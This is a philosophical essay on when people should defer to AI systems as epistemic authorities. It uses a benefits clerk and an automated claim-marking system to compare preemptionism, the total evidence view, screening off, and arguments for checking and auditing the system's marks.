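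It also uses the worry about double counting. Suppose the system shows the clerk a probability rather than just a mark, and gives a claim a 95% chance of being valid, which is odds of 19 to 1. The system has already taken into account a payslip that is four times as likely if the claim is valid as if it isn't. If the clerk then reads the payslip and multiplies the odds by four, she gets 76 to 1, or almost 99%. The increase is unjustified because the payslip already contributed to the 95%.

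Jäger doubts that the general charge of double counting can be justified. If I believe p for a reason r, and then learn that the authority believes p partly because of r, I have learned a new fact that is distinct from r, so it seems I should be able to count both. He is right that the two facts are different, but they can still overlap in the evidence they provide about p. We need a way to work out how much each adds to the other.

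### When a judgement screens off evidence

Let J be the fact that the authority has made a certain judgement, and E be your own evidence. E adds nothing to J if:

P(p given E and J) = P(p given J)

In that case J screens off E. Brian Weatherson's *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* illustrates screening with voters in Massachusetts and Alabama. Learning that a voter lives in Massachusetts gives you good evidence that she voted for Obama. But in the polls he cites, pro-choice voters backed Obama at about the same rate in both states, a little under two to one. So once you know that she is pro-choice, learning which state she lives in barely changes the probability that she voted for him.

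The example also shows a gap in Dormandy's argument, at least as Jäger reports it. Living in Massachusetts and being pro-choice are consistent and logically independent, and neither makes the other less probable. Each is evidence of a vote for Obama, yet together they support that conclusion hardly more than being pro-choice does alone. An argument that your own reason strengthens the case for p must therefore also show that the authority's judgement does not screen that reason off.

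Weatherson asks a related question about a single person. An agent judges that p on the basis of evidence E, and she knows that she has made this judgement. Does she now have two pieces of evidence for p, or does one make the other redundant? Weatherson calls the view that the judgement makes the evidence redundant "Judgments Screen Evidence". This view seems odd when applied to one's own judgement if the evidence is still at hand. If the clerk misread a payslip this morning, she should look at the payslip rather than her note of what she concluded from it. The view is more plausible when someone else makes the judgement, using evidence and skills that one lacks.

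Even then, the judgement must have taken proper account of E. Suppose the system's figure is exactly the proportion of valid claims among all claims with the same evidence as this one, payslip included. Every claim that has such a payslip and that the system puts at 95% then belongs to a group in which 95% are valid, so 95% of all these claims are valid. The clerk can therefore ignore the payslip, even if she doesn't know what other evidence the system used.

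Suppose instead that the system can't read handwritten payslips and skips them. Overall, 95% of the claims it rates as 95% likely to be valid may still be valid. But the share may be far lower among those with a handwritten payslip for a large amount. A good overall record therefore doesn't show that the system's judgement screens off a particular kind of evidence. An audit could test this by checking claims with that kind of evidence separately.

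An authority can also make a mistake in using evidence. If two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get the same answer, each should become more confident, even though both used the same figures, because their agreement makes it less likely that either miscalculated. This explains why agreement with an authority can strengthen a belief, as Jäger says it should. But the clerk still shouldn't give the payslip its full weight a second time, because she has learned only that the system probably didn't misread it.

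Screening also reveals a weakness in Grundmann's argument. He assumes that if Sara counts her everyday experience at all, it must move her at least slightly away from Einstein's credence. But if Einstein's judgement screens off her experience, she should give that experience no further weight. She could consider all her evidence, as the total evidence view recommends, and still arrive at Einstein's credence. If Einstein's judgement did not take her evidence into account, Grundmann's own conditions leave her free to use it. So Grundmann's version of preemptionism and the total evidence view will often recommend the same credence.

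They still differ about what Sara's belief should rest on, and perhaps about what to advise people who weigh evidence badly. For example, if a clerk knows that she always takes a few points off for payslips the system has already counted, she would do better to ignore them.

### Doubts about the authority

So far the clerk has been sure that the system is better placed than she is. Bokros extends the model to people who are less sure, and has them average the two credences. Let w be your credence that the authority is your superior on the question. Then:

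your new credence = w × the authority's credence + (1 − w) × your old credence

Suppose the system gives a claim a 95% chance of being valid, and the clerk had given it 30% based on the same documents. If she is 90% sure that the system is better placed to judge, her new credence is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 88.5%. If she is 99% sure, it is about 94%. Her own estimate stops affecting the result only if she is completely sure, in which case her credence is 95%.

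Bokros concludes that the total evidence view is nearly always correct, because hardly anyone should be completely certain that another person is her superior. This makes little practical difference when a layperson consults a real expert, since her own opinion will usually count for very little. The formula also assumes that she has no evidence the authority lacks. If she has such evidence, averaging can give the wrong answer.

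### The document the system never saw

Imagine a chief inspector announces that she is fairly sure who committed a murder. An amateur detective then finds evidence that he knows the police have missed, and it seems to point to somebody else. According to the philosopher Adam Elga, the amateur should believe what the inspector would believe if she had his evidence as well. Bokros agrees that this would be the most accurate credence but doubts that an amateur can often work out what it is. The amateur hasn't seen the police files, and his discovery might fit the inspector's theory better than his own.

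Sometimes the calculation is easier. Suppose the system gives a claim a 95% chance of being valid, and the clerk has a letter that came by post and never reached the system. In it a landlord writes that the claimant moved out in June. Suppose such a letter is 40 times likelier to turn up if the claim is invalid than if it is valid, and is otherwise unrelated to the evidence the system used. The clerk starts with the system's odds and multiplies them by the relative likelihood of the letter:

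19/1 × 1/40 = 19/40

The odds that the claim is valid have fallen from 19:1 to 19:40, which is a probability of 19/59, or about 32%. The clerk has taken the system's judgement at face value and added one piece of information it lacked. She did not have to assess the rest of the file or be better than the system at assessing files.

If she followed Zagzebski's wording and let the mark replace all her other reasons, she would stay at 95%, even though the claim is now more likely to be invalid than valid. The averaging formula would also keep her close to 95%, because she is 99% sure that the system is generally superior.

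The fall to 32% depends on the letter being unrelated to the evidence the system used. If the system had already processed the letter, the probability should stay at 95%, and a clerk who lowered it to 32% would be counting the letter twice. In an intermediate case, the system never had the letter but did have a bank statement showing that the rent payments stopped in June, and its 95% already allows for this. Given the bank statement, the letter might be only twice as likely if the claim is invalid as if it is valid. The odds that the claim is valid would then be 19 to 2, a probability of about 90%.

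The strength of the evidence also matters. If the letter were unrelated to the rest of the file but only five times as likely for an invalid claim as for a valid one, the odds would be 19 to 5, and the claim would still have a 79% chance of being valid. A document the system never saw would bring that chance below a half only if it were more than 19 times as likely for an invalid claim as for a valid one.

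Preemptionists can accept the figure of 32% and say that the clerk no longer has to treat the system as an authority on this claim once she has the letter. Constantin and Grundmann argue similarly about an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible on a certain night. If you look up at a clear sky that night and see no comet, you may trust what you see, because the astronomer is no longer your authority on that question. Jäger objects that, by the same reasoning, she would also lose her authority if you looked up and saw the comet just where she said it would be.

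Whichever description is better, the clerk needs to know whether the system has taken her evidence into account. Under Grundmann's conditions, a layperson should in effect assume that the expert has considered her evidence unless she has reason to think otherwise. Jäger asks what justifies this assumption, and retells the philosopher Joseph Bocheński's story about his pilot training. Bocheński had carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński eventually followed him, but he seems to have had good reasons for his plan, and nothing suggests that the instructor had considered them.

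In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) requires less of the user, who may withhold deference when it is merely plausible that the system did not consider her reasons. The clerk may not have to presume anything, because if the office records which documents the system processed for each claim, she can check whether the landlord's letter is among them. Even if it is, she will need some evidence that the system can read such letters properly.

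## Can a machine be the kind of source that replaces your own reasons?

The track-record argument is based on how often two judges are right, and neither has to be a person. If the marking system decides more claims correctly than the clerk, the argument seems to apply to it as it would to a human expert. But preemptionists have mostly written about experts who hold beliefs and tell others about them, and a marking system may do neither.

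### Authority without beliefs

Philosophers usually define an epistemic authority as someone who knows more than we do about some domain and can pass that knowledge on through testimony. Most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something. An AI system without beliefs or intentions would not be an authority under these definitions, however accurate it was.

*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell 2026) reports Rico Hauswald's proposal to change the definition of an epistemic authority. People already defer to some things that don't testify or don't have beliefs in the ordinary sense. So Hauswald defines an epistemic authority as anything that indicates whether a proposition is true strongly enough that we should adopt the attitude it suggests. On this definition, the system's marks could make it an authority for the clerk.

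Lange reaches a similar conclusion from Jäger's definition of an authority. On that definition, an authority is in a much better position than you in some domain, and you correctly believe that it is able and prepared to help you reach a goal such as knowledge. Lange argues that some AI systems play this role and calls them artificial epistemic authorities. They already give useful information and advice, and in narrow domains they make fewer mistakes than human experts. They also find patterns in data that no person could find, so their users are roughly in the position of laypeople relative to experts.

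It is odd to describe a machine as "prepared to help". Lange thinks that a superior position and reliability matter more than beliefs or an intention to communicate. He also argues that we should reject definitions of authority that require beliefs, since AI systems already seem to serve as authorities. This won't persuade someone who starts from such a definition, because she can say that people merely rely on these systems.

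Bell doubts that the dispute has a right answer, because philosophers introduced the concept of an epistemic authority for their own theoretical purposes. The clerk can set the term aside and ask whether the system has what would make it reasonable to let a mark replace her reading of the file.

### Does a thermometer already preempt?

Bell objects that Hauswald's definition of epistemic authority is too broad because it reduces authority to reliability. A tree's rings would count as an epistemic authority because they reliably indicate the tree's age, and thermometers and calculators would count too.

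Suppose a father feels his daughter's forehead and thinks she has a fever, but the thermometer reads 36.8°C. He will probably go by the thermometer and give the forehead no further weight. This looks like preemption, though the total evidence view explains it just as well. The feel of her forehead was only a rough guide to her temperature, and it adds no further evidence about it now that he has a far better guide. The reading gives him no reason to disregard other signs of illness, such as a rash on her arm.

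A calculator is more like Raz's arbitrator, because it works from the same considerations as the person who consults it. Suppose the clerk adds up four wages in her head and gets £1,402, but the calculator gives £1,412. She should drop her own total rather than split the difference, since £1,407 is almost certainly wrong. She can still wonder whether she typed the wages correctly or whether one of them belongs in the sum, because the calculator only adds the numbers she enters.

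So a source may not need beliefs or goodwill for its output to replace someone's own reasoning, but it must have used the evidence she has, and used it better than she can. The marking system is like a calculator when it adds up income, but less so when it uses a tenancy agreement and bank statements to work out who lives with whom, because the clerk may not know which documents affected the answer or how.

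Philosophers also disagree about whether AI systems are instruments or experts. Boisseau (2026) argues against comparing them with human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that people who make the comparison mean that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that something can perhaps be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

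Kerasidou and Kerasidou ask whether medical AI could be an epistemic authority that challenges doctors' authority. They start from Popowicz's view that a doctor's authority comes from the scientific method behind medical practice, and they argue that medical AI uses a different method. This may show that an AI system lacks a doctor's kind of authority. But if the system reads a certain type of scan better than a doctor does, she can't work out from the difference in method how much weight to give her own reading when they disagree.

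### Understanding and accountability

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024), by Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, denies that AI systems can be experts. It draws on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the knower's intellectual abilities. On this account, an expert must understand her subject and show certain intellectual abilities, and high predictive accuracy provides neither. But when a person successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking, the two can form a hybrid agent that is both an expert and an authority.

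In the benefits office, the clerk and the system together might then be an authority for the claimant, but the system alone would not be an expert to whom the clerk must defer. However, a clerk who passes every mark without reading it has probably not made the system part of her thinking.

Even if the system isn't an expert, it could still be an authority. Lange treats expertise as an absolute standard, which requires knowing more than most people in the community, and authority as relative to a particular person. A system could be an authority for a new clerk but not for her supervisor. Ferrario and his coauthors think AI can have weak authority in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, a notice from IBME, a medical ethics institute in Zurich.

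Scientists in a large team can't check everything their colleagues do, and often lack the training to try, so they have to trust one another. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, holds that this kind of trust makes sense only toward someone who can take responsibility for her actions. A scientist may still use an instrument she doesn't understand, as long as someone else understands it and takes responsibility for it, just as people crossing a bridge trust the engineers.

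Koskinen argues that many AI systems break this arrangement, using a distinction by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque in the ordinary way if you don't know how it works but could learn. It is essentially opaque if nobody could fully grasp it, for example because the computations are too fast and complex. In that case even the developers can't vouch for the system as an engineer vouches for a bridge. Koskinen describes a small printed patch of colours that makes image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else is in the picture. Its designers had some idea why it works, but the explanation isn't entirely clear.

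Durán and Formanek defend computational reliabilism, the view that scientists can be justified in relying on an opaque process if testing, expert knowledge and a history of successful use show that its results are reliable. Koskinen agrees that this describes scientific practice well, but objects that it covers only reliance, not trust. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, disagrees with Koskinen about trust and maintains that scientists don't need full transparency to trust AI-based science.

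The difference between trust and reliance matters here because only one of the two arguments for preemption depends on trust. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor" such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. We rely on a lamp to light up, but we don't expect an apology when it fails. Keren's argument begins with a belief in someone's trustworthiness, so it doesn't apply to an AI system that lacks the extra factor. The track-record argument still applies, because a system that nobody could sensibly blame might still be right in 80 of its 100 disagreements with the clerk.

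Duede challenges the track-record argument too, at least for deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI systems. Duede argues that neither the general success of deep learning in science nor a particular model's past performance on new data can by itself justify believing that the model is reliable. If so, the office needs both a good score on last year's claims and some reason to think the system will keep working when, say, a large local employer changes the layout of its payslips.

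Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues against Hauswald that large language models can't be epistemic authorities if nobody can hold them accountable. Accountability improves many human judgements because people take more care when they expect blame for their mistakes. But a machine doesn't need the threat of blame to be accurate, so it is unclear why a lack of accountability should by itself count against its answers. Mizrahi also objects that these models are "bullshit machines", using a philosopher's term for speech produced without concern for the truth. Hauswald has since replied in "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?", published in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective.

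*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) defends a weaker requirement, that a machine's output can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. The benefits office could meet this requirement if its head accepted responsibility for the marks, and the clerk might then be better described as deferring to the office. Accepting responsibility would not make the marks more accurate, so the head would still need an audit first.

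### Three objections that may be stronger for machines

Lange defines AI preemptionism as the view that the output of a recognised artificial authority should replace the user's own reasons for or against a proposition. He thinks the track-record argument makes this view tempting, especially because some AI systems in narrow domains don't get tired, share certain human biases, or face social or economic pressure. The lack of pressure is less reassuring in a benefits office, which might choose a system because it refuses more claims.

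He nevertheless rejects AI preemptionism, because he thinks that three of the usual objections to preemptionism become stronger when the authority is a machine.

One concern is that an authority may not have considered everything its audience knows. A user who has seen an AI system succeed many times, and can't see how it works, may assume that its output already reflects her reasons. She might then set aside more of her evidence than she would for a human expert. Lange offers this as a concern, not an experimental finding.

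Lange also expects machines to make it harder to escape a bad authority. A member of a corrupt community can sometimes notice that its leader is biased or contradicts himself. An AI system may help determine what its users see, and Lange argues that it gives fewer signs of failure, since it shows no hesitation, self-doubt or accessible reasoning. This seems too general, because some systems give a claim a 55% chance of being valid, which indicates doubt, and some language models write out reasons for their answers. But a written explanation can be misleading. Koskinen points out that when a second model explains an opaque system's result, nobody can guarantee that the explanation matches how the system reached it.

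The remaining objection is that a person who sets her own reasons aside for a machine's answer may not know what supports it. If a human expert doesn't explain her judgement, a colleague can often reconstruct some of her reasoning, because they share methods and training. A doctor who lets an opaque system's diagnosis replace her own reasoning may have no idea which features of the scan mattered most. Lange says that her belief is then cut off from its basis, with nothing to take the basis's place. This is a serious loss if she has to explain the diagnosis to the patient or recognise the next unusual case, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis is less likely to be correct.

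### When to withhold deference

Lange proposes that a user should defer to an artificial authority unless at least one of four conditions holds, in which case she should withhold or revisit her deference. The conditions might arise in the benefits office as follows.

| Lange's condition | Example | Where the office could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the system's validated domain | A claim from a self-employed fisherman, when the office has tested the system only on employees | Records of the tests |
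| **Signs of unreliability:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors | The system keeps wrongly refusing tenants of one housing association | Audits and appeals |
| **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees | An experienced caseworker thinks the claimant is eligible | A second opinion |
| **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | A landlord's letter came by post and nobody scanned it | The clerk's own knowledge of the claim |

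Lange presents this as a total evidence view. But if none of the conditions holds and "defer" means adopting the system's answer, the clerk's own reading of the payslips makes no difference to what she believes, which is what a preemptionist would recommend. Grundmann's preemptionism also makes exceptions for evidence the expert hasn't considered and for disagreement among experts. So he and Lange would probably give the clerk the same advice on most claims.

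Lange could answer that deferring only means giving the output a great deal of weight, and he does write that users should give AI recommendations "significant epistemic weight". The two views could then lead to different decisions when the clerk has read the file carefully and is very confident that the system is wrong. But the rule doesn't specify how much her reading should count, so she would need something like a probability model to apply it.

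The clerk also has to know what to do when she doesn't defer to the system. Suppose the system gives a claim a 95% chance of being valid, while she has read the same documents and thinks the chance is 50%. She also has a letter that the system wasn't given. The letter is unrelated to the rest of the file and is five times as likely to turn up if the claim is invalid as if it is valid. If she ignores the system and updates her own estimate using the letter, the odds that the claim is valid fall from 1:1 to 1:5, a probability of about 17%. If she updates the system's estimate instead, the probability is about 79%, as in the earlier example.

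If the system's estimate was the better one, the clerk who ignores it will refuse a claim that is probably valid. Lange's further advice can prevent this mistake. He suggests that a user with new evidence ask the system for an updated assessment, or weigh her own reasoning against its conclusion. The letter is a reason to revise the system's answer rather than to start again without the system.

The condition about novel evidence creates another difficulty. An auditor could discover the housing association problem without knowing anything about today's claims, but only someone who knows about the letter can notice that the system didn't have it. The clerk must therefore keep track of her own evidence well enough to compare it with what the system received, though she can do this without deciding for herself whether the claimant is eligible.

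The condition applies only to reasons the user already has. A clerk who never opens the post has no novel evidence, so the rule tells her to defer, while a more careful colleague would not defer on the same claim. The rule works well only if someone also has a duty to find out what the system might have missed.

Lange relies on users being active in this way. He argues that his account protects their skills and gives an epistemic reason for human oversight, because someone has to notice when one of the conditions holds. How much skill it protects depends on how often a condition holds. If three claims in a hundred meet one, the clerk defers on the other 97, and after a few years she may be no better at reading payslips than a colleague who always defers.

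Lange thinks few current AI systems will easily qualify as artificial authorities. To qualify, a system must be consistently accurate in its domain, there must be a way to check its reliability over time, and its users must be able to detect when one of the conditions holds. He thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical testing. An office that has never audited its marking system can't use either AI preemptionism or Lange's rule to justify telling clerks to defer to it.

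### Is distrust of algorithms a fear of preemption?

Lange mentions Wolkenstein as one of the few other philosophers who have applied theories of epistemic authority to AI. Wolkenstein suggests that people who distrust opaque medical algorithms are partly afraid of preemption. A patient may hear that an algorithm is better than doctors and conclude that its diagnosis should replace whatever she and her doctor think. Her doctor may lack the time or ability to challenge it. A blood test seems to leave the doctor something to interpret, but a diagnosis can seem final. Wolkenstein offers this as a hypothesis and knows of no study that has tested it.

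The argument runs:

1. What causes and justifies distrust of these algorithms is the assumption that their diagnoses should replace all our other reasons.
2. That assumption is false, because preemptionism is false.
3. So the distrust is not justified.

The conclusion follows only if patients have no other good reason for distrust. A patient might also know that an algorithm has performed badly on people like her. And a patient who fears that her hospital will treat the diagnosis as final gets little comfort from learning that preemptionism is false, because the hospital may treat it as final anyway.

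Wolkenstein recommends a "healthy mistrust" of algorithms that depends on the situation, because the objections to preemptionism are also reasons to keep some precautions. A patient with no earlier opinion or test result has nothing for the algorithm's diagnosis to replace, and once the algorithm has proved reliable, she can accept its diagnosis much as she would accept a doctor's. If an earlier test contradicts the diagnosis, someone should weigh the two, for example by comparing the past records of the test and the algorithm. Further safeguards should require higher stakes, so a decision about chemotherapy would justify more of them than a decision about a mild rash.

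Wolkenstein allows that the safeguard could be another algorithm that monitors whether the first works reliably, even if nobody can fully understand the second one either. So even if preemptionism is false and somebody or something should check the marks, it doesn't follow that the clerk should.

### When the right answer is not enough

The clerk consults the system because she wants to decide claims correctly, but someone who discusses her life with a chatbot may want more than correct answers. *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare* (Lange 2026) starts from an argument by Sedlakova and colleagues (2025) that conversational AI can't meet the conditions for epistemic trust in therapy. Lange accepts this, but points out that patients will treat what a chatbot writes as reasons anyway. He argues that they can rationally give those reasons weight in proportion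 to the chatbot's demonstrated reliability, while taking account of the context and remaining ready to reconsider.

He argues that preemption is especially harmful here because therapy is supposed to develop self-knowledge, critical reflection and the ability to bring one's reasons together. Suppose a chatbot suggests that a woman avoids her sister out of envy. If she believes this just because the chatbot wrote it, and stops considering what she remembers of their quarrels, she may end up with a true belief about her motives without getting any better at examining them. The chatbot may also have missed something important, since she has memories and feelings she has never described to it.

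Lange leaves open whether patients can keep their deference at the right level. Users tend to treat conversational AI as a person over long interactions. A patient who weighs the chatbot's suggestions carefully in the first week may come to treat it much like a trusted therapist, even if it is no more reliable than before. A clinician could check for this by occasionally asking her which suggestions she has rejected, and why.

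## Does a preemptive reason forbid looking, or only acting on what you find?

Suppose the marking system can give the clerk a preemptive reason, at least on the kinds of claim for which the office has tested it. It is still unclear what she has a reason not to do. There are three main possibilities:

- **Inquiry reading.** She has a reason not to examine the considerations that the mark replaces, so she should leave the file closed.
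- **Verdict reading.** She may examine them, but she has a reason not to let what she finds alter the decision.
- **Motive reading.** She has a reason not to examine them as a precaution against the system's mistakes, but she may examine them for some other purpose.

### Looking without acting

Raz rejected the inquiry reading. *Requiem for a Concept* (Moore 2023) quotes his explanation that a person may go through the excluded arguments to amuse himself or as an exercise, "so long as he does not trust his judgment enough to act on it". His own view is close to the verdict reading, so the neighbour who lost the arbitration over the fence may keep rehearsing his case as long as he pays.

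Raz also denied that excluded reasons lose their force. Moore describes the kind of case Raz used, in which someone does the right thing by a lucky mistake. Suppose the clerk means to refuse a claim marked ineligible but presses the wrong key and pays it, and the claimant was in fact entitled. She didn't act on the payslip, so she did nothing that her preemptive reason excluded, yet she did what all the reasons together supported. The payslip was a good reason to pay the claim, though not one for her to act on. A tribunal that doesn't defer to the marks can still rely on the payslip.

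Moore doubts that one meaning of exclusion fits all of Raz's examples. A promise or an order can change what someone has reason to do, whereas a weather forecast only helps us judge which of the reasons for and against a picnic apply today. He therefore argues that if expert advice excludes anything, it must do so in a different sense. (He adds that Raz apparently changed his mind about expert advice by 2010.) The marks are more like forecasts than orders, so perhaps the inquiry reading suits them better. Moore lists several ordinary reasons to stop thinking about a choice, such as the effort of finding out more, diminishing returns, and known biases in how we think about certain considerations.

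But these grounds depend on the clerk and her circumstances. The track-record argument gives her a reason not to overturn marks, but she can read a file without overturning anything. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that a person can't expect to do worse by gathering more evidence before she acts, assuming that gathering it takes no money, time or effort and that she uses it correctly. A clerk who overturns the mark whenever she reads a sad covering letter isn't using the evidence correctly. She might decide more claims correctly if she left the letters unread, but a more disciplined colleague doesn't have this reason to avoid them.

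The verdict reading is awkward for an office because, if nothing the clerk finds may alter the decision, her reading the file does this claimant no good. She might add up the income twice, find both times that the system has counted one job as two, and refuse the claim anyway. Her note of the disagreement could still help in an audit, but it would not get the claimant any rent money.

### Scope and clear mistakes

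The verdict reading is less harsh if the reason excludes only some considerations. In Raz's terms, a preemptive reason's scope is the class of reasons it excludes. If a mark's scope is limited to what the system took into account, the clerk can still act on a letter the system never processed.

The scope can also depend on the task. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that a person can both trust and distrust the same system, trusting it with the tasks it was trained for and distrusting it beyond them. The clerk could then accept the marks on ordinary wages without checking them and question those on fishing income. But somebody has to decide which kind of claim is on the screen, and the clerk can't rely on the mark for that.

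In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz raises another possible limit when he distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, though the mistake may be very small. A total that is wrong by several thousand may go unnoticed unless someone redoes the whole sum. Raz takes no position on whether an authority's directives stop binding us when they are clearly wrong. He argues that even if they did, the authority could still save us work, because we can notice a clear mistake without repeating the authority's reasoning.

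The clerk could accept the system's marks except where a mistake is clear. If the file lists wages of £212.40, £190, £200 and £198, a total of exactly £800 is clearly wrong, though only by 40p. But if the system has counted a £600 job twice, the total may look normal. Claimants mostly need protection from great mistakes, and the exception gives them that protection only when a great mistake is also clear. Even then, the clerk has to open the file and compare the total with the wages to spot it.

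*Second-Order Reasons* (1989), a critique of Raz, argues that people in institutions often rely on second-order reasons that do not isolate them from the underlying considerations, and that they need some familiarity with those considerations to use such reasons. An instruction to follow the mark unless doing so would defeat the purpose of the housing rules seems to work this way. The clerk must give the mark priority, but she can follow the instruction only if she knows something about the claim and what the rules are for.

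### The camera that makes training films

The motive reading, which comes from Keren, is that trust excludes acting in order to guard against a risk. If the shop owner switches on the camera only to make a recording for training future staff, and not in case her employee steals, Keren says the employee can't complain that she doesn't trust him. Similarly, parents who phone the babysitter just to thank her are not checking on her.

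In a footnote, Keren applies this to thought and adopts Raz's point about reflection. A trusting person may think back over her dealings with someone out of nostalgia if she knows it won't affect what she does. But Keren also extends the exclusion to reflection that is "apt to motivate a precautionary attitude", even if it began for another reason.

That extension matters to a clerk who opens a file to train a colleague, because she may well become suspicious if she finds a mistake. A conscientious clerk can hardly know in advance that she won't. Similarly, the shop owner may see someone stealing from the till while she edits her training film. It would be absurd for either to ignore what she found because she was looking for something else. So the training camera example shows that looking need not express distrust, but it doesn't show that someone can look thoroughly and be sure of keeping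 her trust.

Motives can also be mixed. The clerk may open a file partly to train her colleague and partly because she is uneasy about the mark. Moore says he never saw Raz address such cases, but gives a legal parallel. The US Supreme Court has held that Congress may use its taxing power only to raise revenue, not to regulate, and has treated a law as meeting this requirement if its "primary motive" was raising revenue. A similar test for the clerk would depend on which of her two motives was the main one. She may not know, and her manager can't tell by watching her read.

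### Waiting for a sign

Perhaps the clerk can keep her trust and still catch some mistakes, as long as she doesn't go looking for them. *Caveat Usor*, a short paper on trust in AI, defends a position like this. It adopts Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude, but argues that nobody should trust an AI system blindly, however well designed it is. It holds that trust should come with epistemic vigilance, a disposition to suspend the unquestioning attitude, at least for a while, when signs of malfunction or unreliability appear. The paper distinguishes this disposition from actively searching for such signs, which it considers incompatible with trust.

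On this view, the clerk can pass marks without further thought until one appears before the documents have finished uploading. She then temporarily stops trusting the system and opens the file. The slogan "let the user beware" may be a little misleading, since a buyer who follows the original advice, "let the buyer beware", usually inspects the goods before paying.

Keren seems stricter, because he writes that reasons for trust are also reasons against "being attuned to such evidence". On his view, a clerk who watches for signs of failure as a precaution would not trust the system completely. But Keren allows for incomplete trust, so the two views could agree about what the clerk does and differ only on whether to call her trust complete.

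A more practical problem is that many mistakes give no sign. If the system skips handwritten payslips, its marks on those claims look like any others. Suppose it marks 10,000 claims a year and gets 400 wrong, and 100 of those mistakes come with some sign, such as an impossible income. A perfectly vigilant clerk who never searches will catch those 100 and miss the other 300. She may also conclude that the system is wrong 1% of the time, when the true figure is 4%. Someone who opened 100 files at random from among the marks that showed no sign would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 300, assuming they could recognise a mistake.

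So vigilance is enough only if most serious mistakes are noticeable without a search, and the clerk can't find that out just by being vigilant. Somebody has to search at least once to learn what kinds of mistake the system makes.

### Checking what you already know

Another objection to checking, which doesn't depend on trust, is that it may be irrational to look into a question when you already know the answer. If the system is reliable enough, the clerk may know from the mark that the claimant isn't entitled.

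Woodard's *Why Double-Check?* argues that she can, without losing her knowledge. Woodard distinguishes double-checking from an imitation of it. Eliza is certain that she bought cinema tickets, and looks up the confirmation only to forward it to an anxious friend. Gwenyth thinks she bought them but wants to make sure. Eliza's case is like the training camera, since she goes through the motions of checking without inquiring into anything. Gwenyth is inquiring, and Woodard argues that someone in her position may still know the answer.

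A person who knows something can have several reasons to check it again. She may want to be certain, to know that she knows, or to hold a belief that later evidence won't easily upset. She may also want protection against a different kind of error. In one of Woodard's examples, researchers find certain structures in blood platelets with light microscopes, then look again with an electron microscope, which works by a different physical process. A telephone call to the employer could protect the clerk in the same way, because a smudged payslip would not mislead the employer.

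Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, agrees that people who know something may sometimes check it. Patients hope that a surgeon will look at the chart before an amputation even if the surgeon knows which arm to remove. But Friedman thinks that anyone who is genuinely inquiring into a question suspends judgement on it. On her view, the clerk believes the claimant is ineligible, reopens the question, looks, and then settles it again. Woodard objects that this is unfair to careful people. Of two students who both know the answers in an exam, the better prepared one finishes early and checks her work. It would be odd if she lost her knowledge while checking and the student who ran out of time kept his.

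Friedman also thinks the evidence is sometimes too good for suspending judgement to be reasonable, as when someone having lunch with her mother wonders where her mother is. In her view, investigating again is then a mistake, even if it would produce more evidence, but taking in new information is not. If the building's superintendent calls to say that your stove is off, you can listen. This resembles the difference between vigilance and active search, but it depends on how strong the evidence is, not on trust. A single mark from a system that is wrong on one claim in 25 is not nearly strong enough evidence to make investigating again a mistake.

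If the clerk learns something about how well the system is working, she may even have a duty to look. Palmira (2024) argues in *Higher‐order evidence and the duty to double‐check* that we ought to double-check whenever we acquire higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good our evidence or reasoning is. News that the system has been misreading handwritten payslips would be higher-order evidence about every mark she has accepted on a claim that includes such a payslip.

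High stakes strengthen the case for checking. Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, discusses Jessica Brown's argument that in many cases a person seems to know something but should check it anyway. Suppose one refusal in 50 is wrong, each wrong refusal costs the claimant £2,000, and reading the file would catch a quarter of the wrong refusals without overturning any correct ones. Reading each file would then save claimants £10 on average, so it would be worth doing if it took £5 of the clerk's time. An ordinary reason not to look, such as a long queue, would have to be weighed against that £10. Under the motive reading, a preemptive reason would exclude the £10 from the comparison, because the saving is a reason to take a precaution.

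Keren accepts that a person can firmly believe something and still reasonably take every precaution because the stakes are so high, but he denies that she is then trusting. Woodard's argument is about knowledge, so it doesn't contradict this. A clerk can know that a mark is right, have good reason to check it, and trust the system less than completely. The office should probably want such a clerk if someone could lose her home through a wrong refusal.

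### Which checks does each reading exclude?

The table shows how the three readings apply to a clerk who trusts the system, on the assumption that a mark replaces only the considerations the system has processed.

| Kind of checking | Inquiry reading | Verdict reading | Motive reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weighing the documents again** | Excludes it | Excludes only acting on the result | Excludes it as a precaution |
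| **Item check on one point**, such as adding up the income | Excludes it | Excludes only acting on the result, perhaps with an exception for clear mistakes | Excludes it as a precaution |
| **Item check with new evidence**, such as a letter the system never had | Allows it | Allows it | Excludes seeking the evidence as a precaution |
| **Blind check** | Excludes it, if a hidden mark already gives her a reason | Excludes only overriding the mark afterwards | Excludes it as a precaution |
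| **Watching for signs of failure** | Allows it | Allows it | Excludes searching; noticing is in dispute |
| **System audit** | Excludes the item checks it needs | Allows it | Excludes it as a precaution by someone who already trusts |
| **Appeal by the claimant** | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |

The entries for new evidence depend on the narrow scope. If a mark replaced all the clerk's reasons on the question, as Zagzebski's wording suggests, the inquiry and verdict readings would exclude the letter too.

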